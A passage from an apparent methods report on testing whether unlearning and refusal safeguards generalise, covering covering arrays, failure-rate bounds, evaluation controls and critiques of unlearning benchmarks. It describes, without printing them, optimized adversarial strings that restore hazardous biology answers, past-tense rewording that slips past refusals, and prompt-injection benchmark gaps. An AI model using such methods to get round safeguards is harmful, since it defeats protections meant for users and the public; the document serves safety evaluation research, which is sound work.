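Covering every triple takes at least 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 tests, and a similar rule achieves this minimum. Covering every set of four values takes at least 5,000 tests, a quarter of all combinations. According to NIST, the number of tests for *n* factors with *v* values each is roughly proportional to *v*^*t* log *n*, where *t* is the number of values combined. Adding another factor therefore requires few extra tests, but adding values to existing factors or covering larger combinations quickly requires many more.

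Random tests cover pairs less efficiently. If the evaluator chose 200 of the combinations at random, the tests would miss about 37% of the pairs of descendant and language.

Evaluators can also measure which combinations their existing tests cover, even if nobody designed those tests as a covering array. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, describes how to do this.

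### What pairwise tests miss

A test of every pair can miss failures that require three or more particular values. Suppose the model answers questions about taxis only when they are in Hindi and the past tense. There are 1,000 combinations of descendant, language and wording, and each of the 200 tests covers a different one. If the evaluator numbered the values at random, the tests have a one in five chance of including this combination. For a failure that depends on all five values, the chance is one in 100.

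In ordinary software, few failures depend on a combination of many values. In one NASA system, NIST reports, a single value triggered 67% of failures, combinations of up to two values triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. No failure in any system NIST studied required more than six values. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends testing combinations of four to six values for strong assurance, but warns that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

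Neural networks may not follow the same pattern. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. It altered each image in 20 ways, using five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths each. It also altered each question in 20 ways, such as adding typos, which gave 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when either the image was slightly blurred or the question had a few confused characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were made.

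Two Qwen models answered some questions correctly after every separate change, but failed 26% to 29% of those questions under at least one combination of changes. They failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests, so an average over all tests would have made the problem look negligible.

Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations.

| How they chose the 25 tests | Share of vulnerable questions found |
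|---|---|
| covering array for pairs | 53–57% |
| strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| combinations that had exposed failures in other models | about 80% |

The covering array did worst, partly because it treated the kind and strength of each change as separate factors. A failure that occurs only with slight blur and moderate character confusion then depends on four values. If the array had treated each of the 20 image changes and 20 question changes as a single value, covering every pair would have required all 400 tests. The guarantee therefore depends on how the evaluator divides requests into factors.

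This suggests using a covering array to explore widely and using the rest of the budget to test combinations that similar models failed on, although it was not a safety test. An array can't cover values missing from the list, such as an unlisted language or a request spread over several messages.

Safety researchers have started to measure coverage in similar ways. *ASTRAL* (2025) generates test prompts from combinations of safety category, writing style and persuasion technique, and suggests combinatorial methods for choosing a smaller set. *RACC* (2026) measures which safety-related concepts the prompts activate inside a model. This measurement might reveal gaps in a written list of categories, but it depends on the harmful prompts used to identify the concepts.

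*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) examined benchmarks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. It classified the attacks by nine properties with two values each, which makes 144 possible pairs of values from different properties. Nineteen of these pairs, or 13%, appeared in none of the benchmarks. Some large benchmarks covered only a narrow set of properties, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of coverage.

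### When a test finds no failures

Suppose an evaluator draws *n* requests at random from a population and the removal works on all of them. If the removal's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/*n*.

If 200 random tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Among the 20,000 combinations about cars, as many as 300 could still fail. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests with no failures.

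The bound does not apply to hand-picked tests, because they may be easier than the rest. A covering array is better at including every pair, but it isn't a simple random sample, so 200 passes on it do not give the same bound either. An evaluator who wants both the bound and coverage of every pair can run a random sample and a separate covering array.

The result also depends on which population of requests is sampled. Testers can sample ordinary user requests to estimate how often the removal fails in everyday use, a rate that could be very low if most users write in English. If they want to estimate the share of combinations that fail, they can sample every combination with equal probability.

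Neither estimate predicts how often a user who searches for failures will succeed. Suppose the model answers every past-tense question about taxis and declines everything else. These questions make up 200 of the 20,000 combinations, or 1%. A user who tries combinations at random needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of getting an answer, but a user who has found the pattern succeeds every time.

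Repeating one prompt tests a safeguard only on that prompt. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 82% of the pairings of prompt and model showed no failures in three attempts, and a small number of pairings caused most of the failures. The pairings with no failures could still have high failure rates, because three attempts are too few for the 3/*n* approximation and the exact 95% upper bound is 63%.

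### Controls

Before comparing methods on held-out combinations, an evaluator should adjust them to work equally well on the trained ones, as Skow and colleagues did. For refusal training, this could mean matching refusal rates on trained requests.

A model that never learned the concept provides the baseline for guessing. If training one is too expensive, the evaluator can at least compare results with those of a similar model that lacks the knowledge.

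A model's failure to produce a concept in a given combination counts as coverage only if the original model could produce it in that combination. Skow and colleagues counted a language as having enough access only if the fine-tuned model gave the correct answers an average probability of at least 10% and fine-tuning had raised that average by at least 5 percentage points.

If a question requires inference, the evaluator should check that the model's reasoning is intact by asking the same kind of question about retained facts. The questions also need checking, and Qian and colleagues used a language model to reject any with more than one valid answer.

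Automatic judges need validation because their scores can be wrong in either direction. In one example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), researchers asked an unlearned model which language an invented author writes in. The probability of the reference answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, but the response still contained the correct language, English.

Vasisht and colleagues tested their refusal detector on 934 responses they had labelled by hand. It was 93.8% accurate but mistook 8.8% of ordinary answers for refusals, so a model that answered every harmless question would appear to have almost 9% spillover. Judges may also be less accurate in some languages or formats than others, so evaluators should check a sample from each.

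Some apparent failures may also be random. Wan and Wang reran the failed tests for the Qwen models, and about 90% failed again. Fewer than 1% of the passing tests they reran failed the second time, so chance could not explain most of the failures.

### Why existing unlearning tests can be inconclusive

Even a controlled test can mislead if it gives a model information that unlearning removed. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* examined an attack that adds an optimized 100-token string to each question. Earlier researchers had used this attack to raise an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

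The paper estimates that it would take about 1,430 bits to encode that many correct answers, and the string can hold about 1,500. The string could therefore have contained the answers, but this rough calculation doesn't show that the model could read them from it.

The researchers then trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B until it had memorized the test, and optimized a string on that copy. Adding the string to questions for the original model raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried information about the answers or helped the model use information already in its weights. A higher score after such an attack is therefore not enough to show that unlearning failed.

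Further training can cause the same problem. When the researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, it also improved on questions about the others. Facts about one invented author should not reveal facts about another, so the questions probably contained patterns that helped the model guess. An evaluator who trained an unlearned model on retained authors could mistake this improvement for recovered knowledge. Giving the same training to a model that never saw the forgotten authors would reveal the mistake.

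Results can also depend on the answer format. With the optimized string, a model scored 53.9% on the biology questions when it chose between answer letters but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Some gap is expected, because random guessing would score 25% with letters and much less with written answers. But the format also changed how the methods compared. Both RMU and NPO slightly reduced attack success when models chose letters. When models wrote answers, RMU reduced it on the biology questions, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's level.

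The paper recommends limiting and disclosing how much information a test adds, reporting results for every format, and checking for memorized text. If a prompt much shorter than a training passage makes the model reproduce that passage, the model very likely still contains it. If no short prompt works, the result is inconclusive.

These experiments used only a few unlearning methods and standard academic datasets, so they show that the problems exist but not how common they are. Coverage tests can have the same problems, especially with long prompts.

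### How recent benchmarks compare

The table compares four benchmarks with this procedure. The second column uses the strict definition of a held-out combination, which requires every part to appear in the removal's training examples.

| Benchmark | Strictly held-out combinations | Harmless neighbors | Distance or worst case | Main missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEE (images) | no, the main tests erase only names | yes | distance, and results by object | equal erasure |
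| SELECT (refusals) | no, the fine-tuning examples include subtopics | yes | distance | equal refusal rates |
| Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor | no, it holds out whole languages | retained facts | worst language | full crossing of languages and paraphrases |
| Leak-Resistant Unlearning | no, it tests new kinds of inference | only a general reasoning test | results by kind of inference | a model that never learned the facts |

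All four evaluations use requests that differ from the removal's examples, but none trains the removal on every part of a combination while holding out the combination itself. When an edited image model still draws a red car, for example, SEE can't show whether the removal failed because of the combination or because its examples included nothing red. The past-tense experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion comes closer, because the repaired model had learned to decline other past-tense requests. But the experiment covered only one new form and one model.

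SEE would be fairly easy to adapt. A researcher could erase cars using half of its 64 prompts for that object and test the model on the other half, with every size, color and material appearing in both. The erasure would also need examples of harmless objects with the same attributes, so the model didn't learn to avoid red or wooden things in general.
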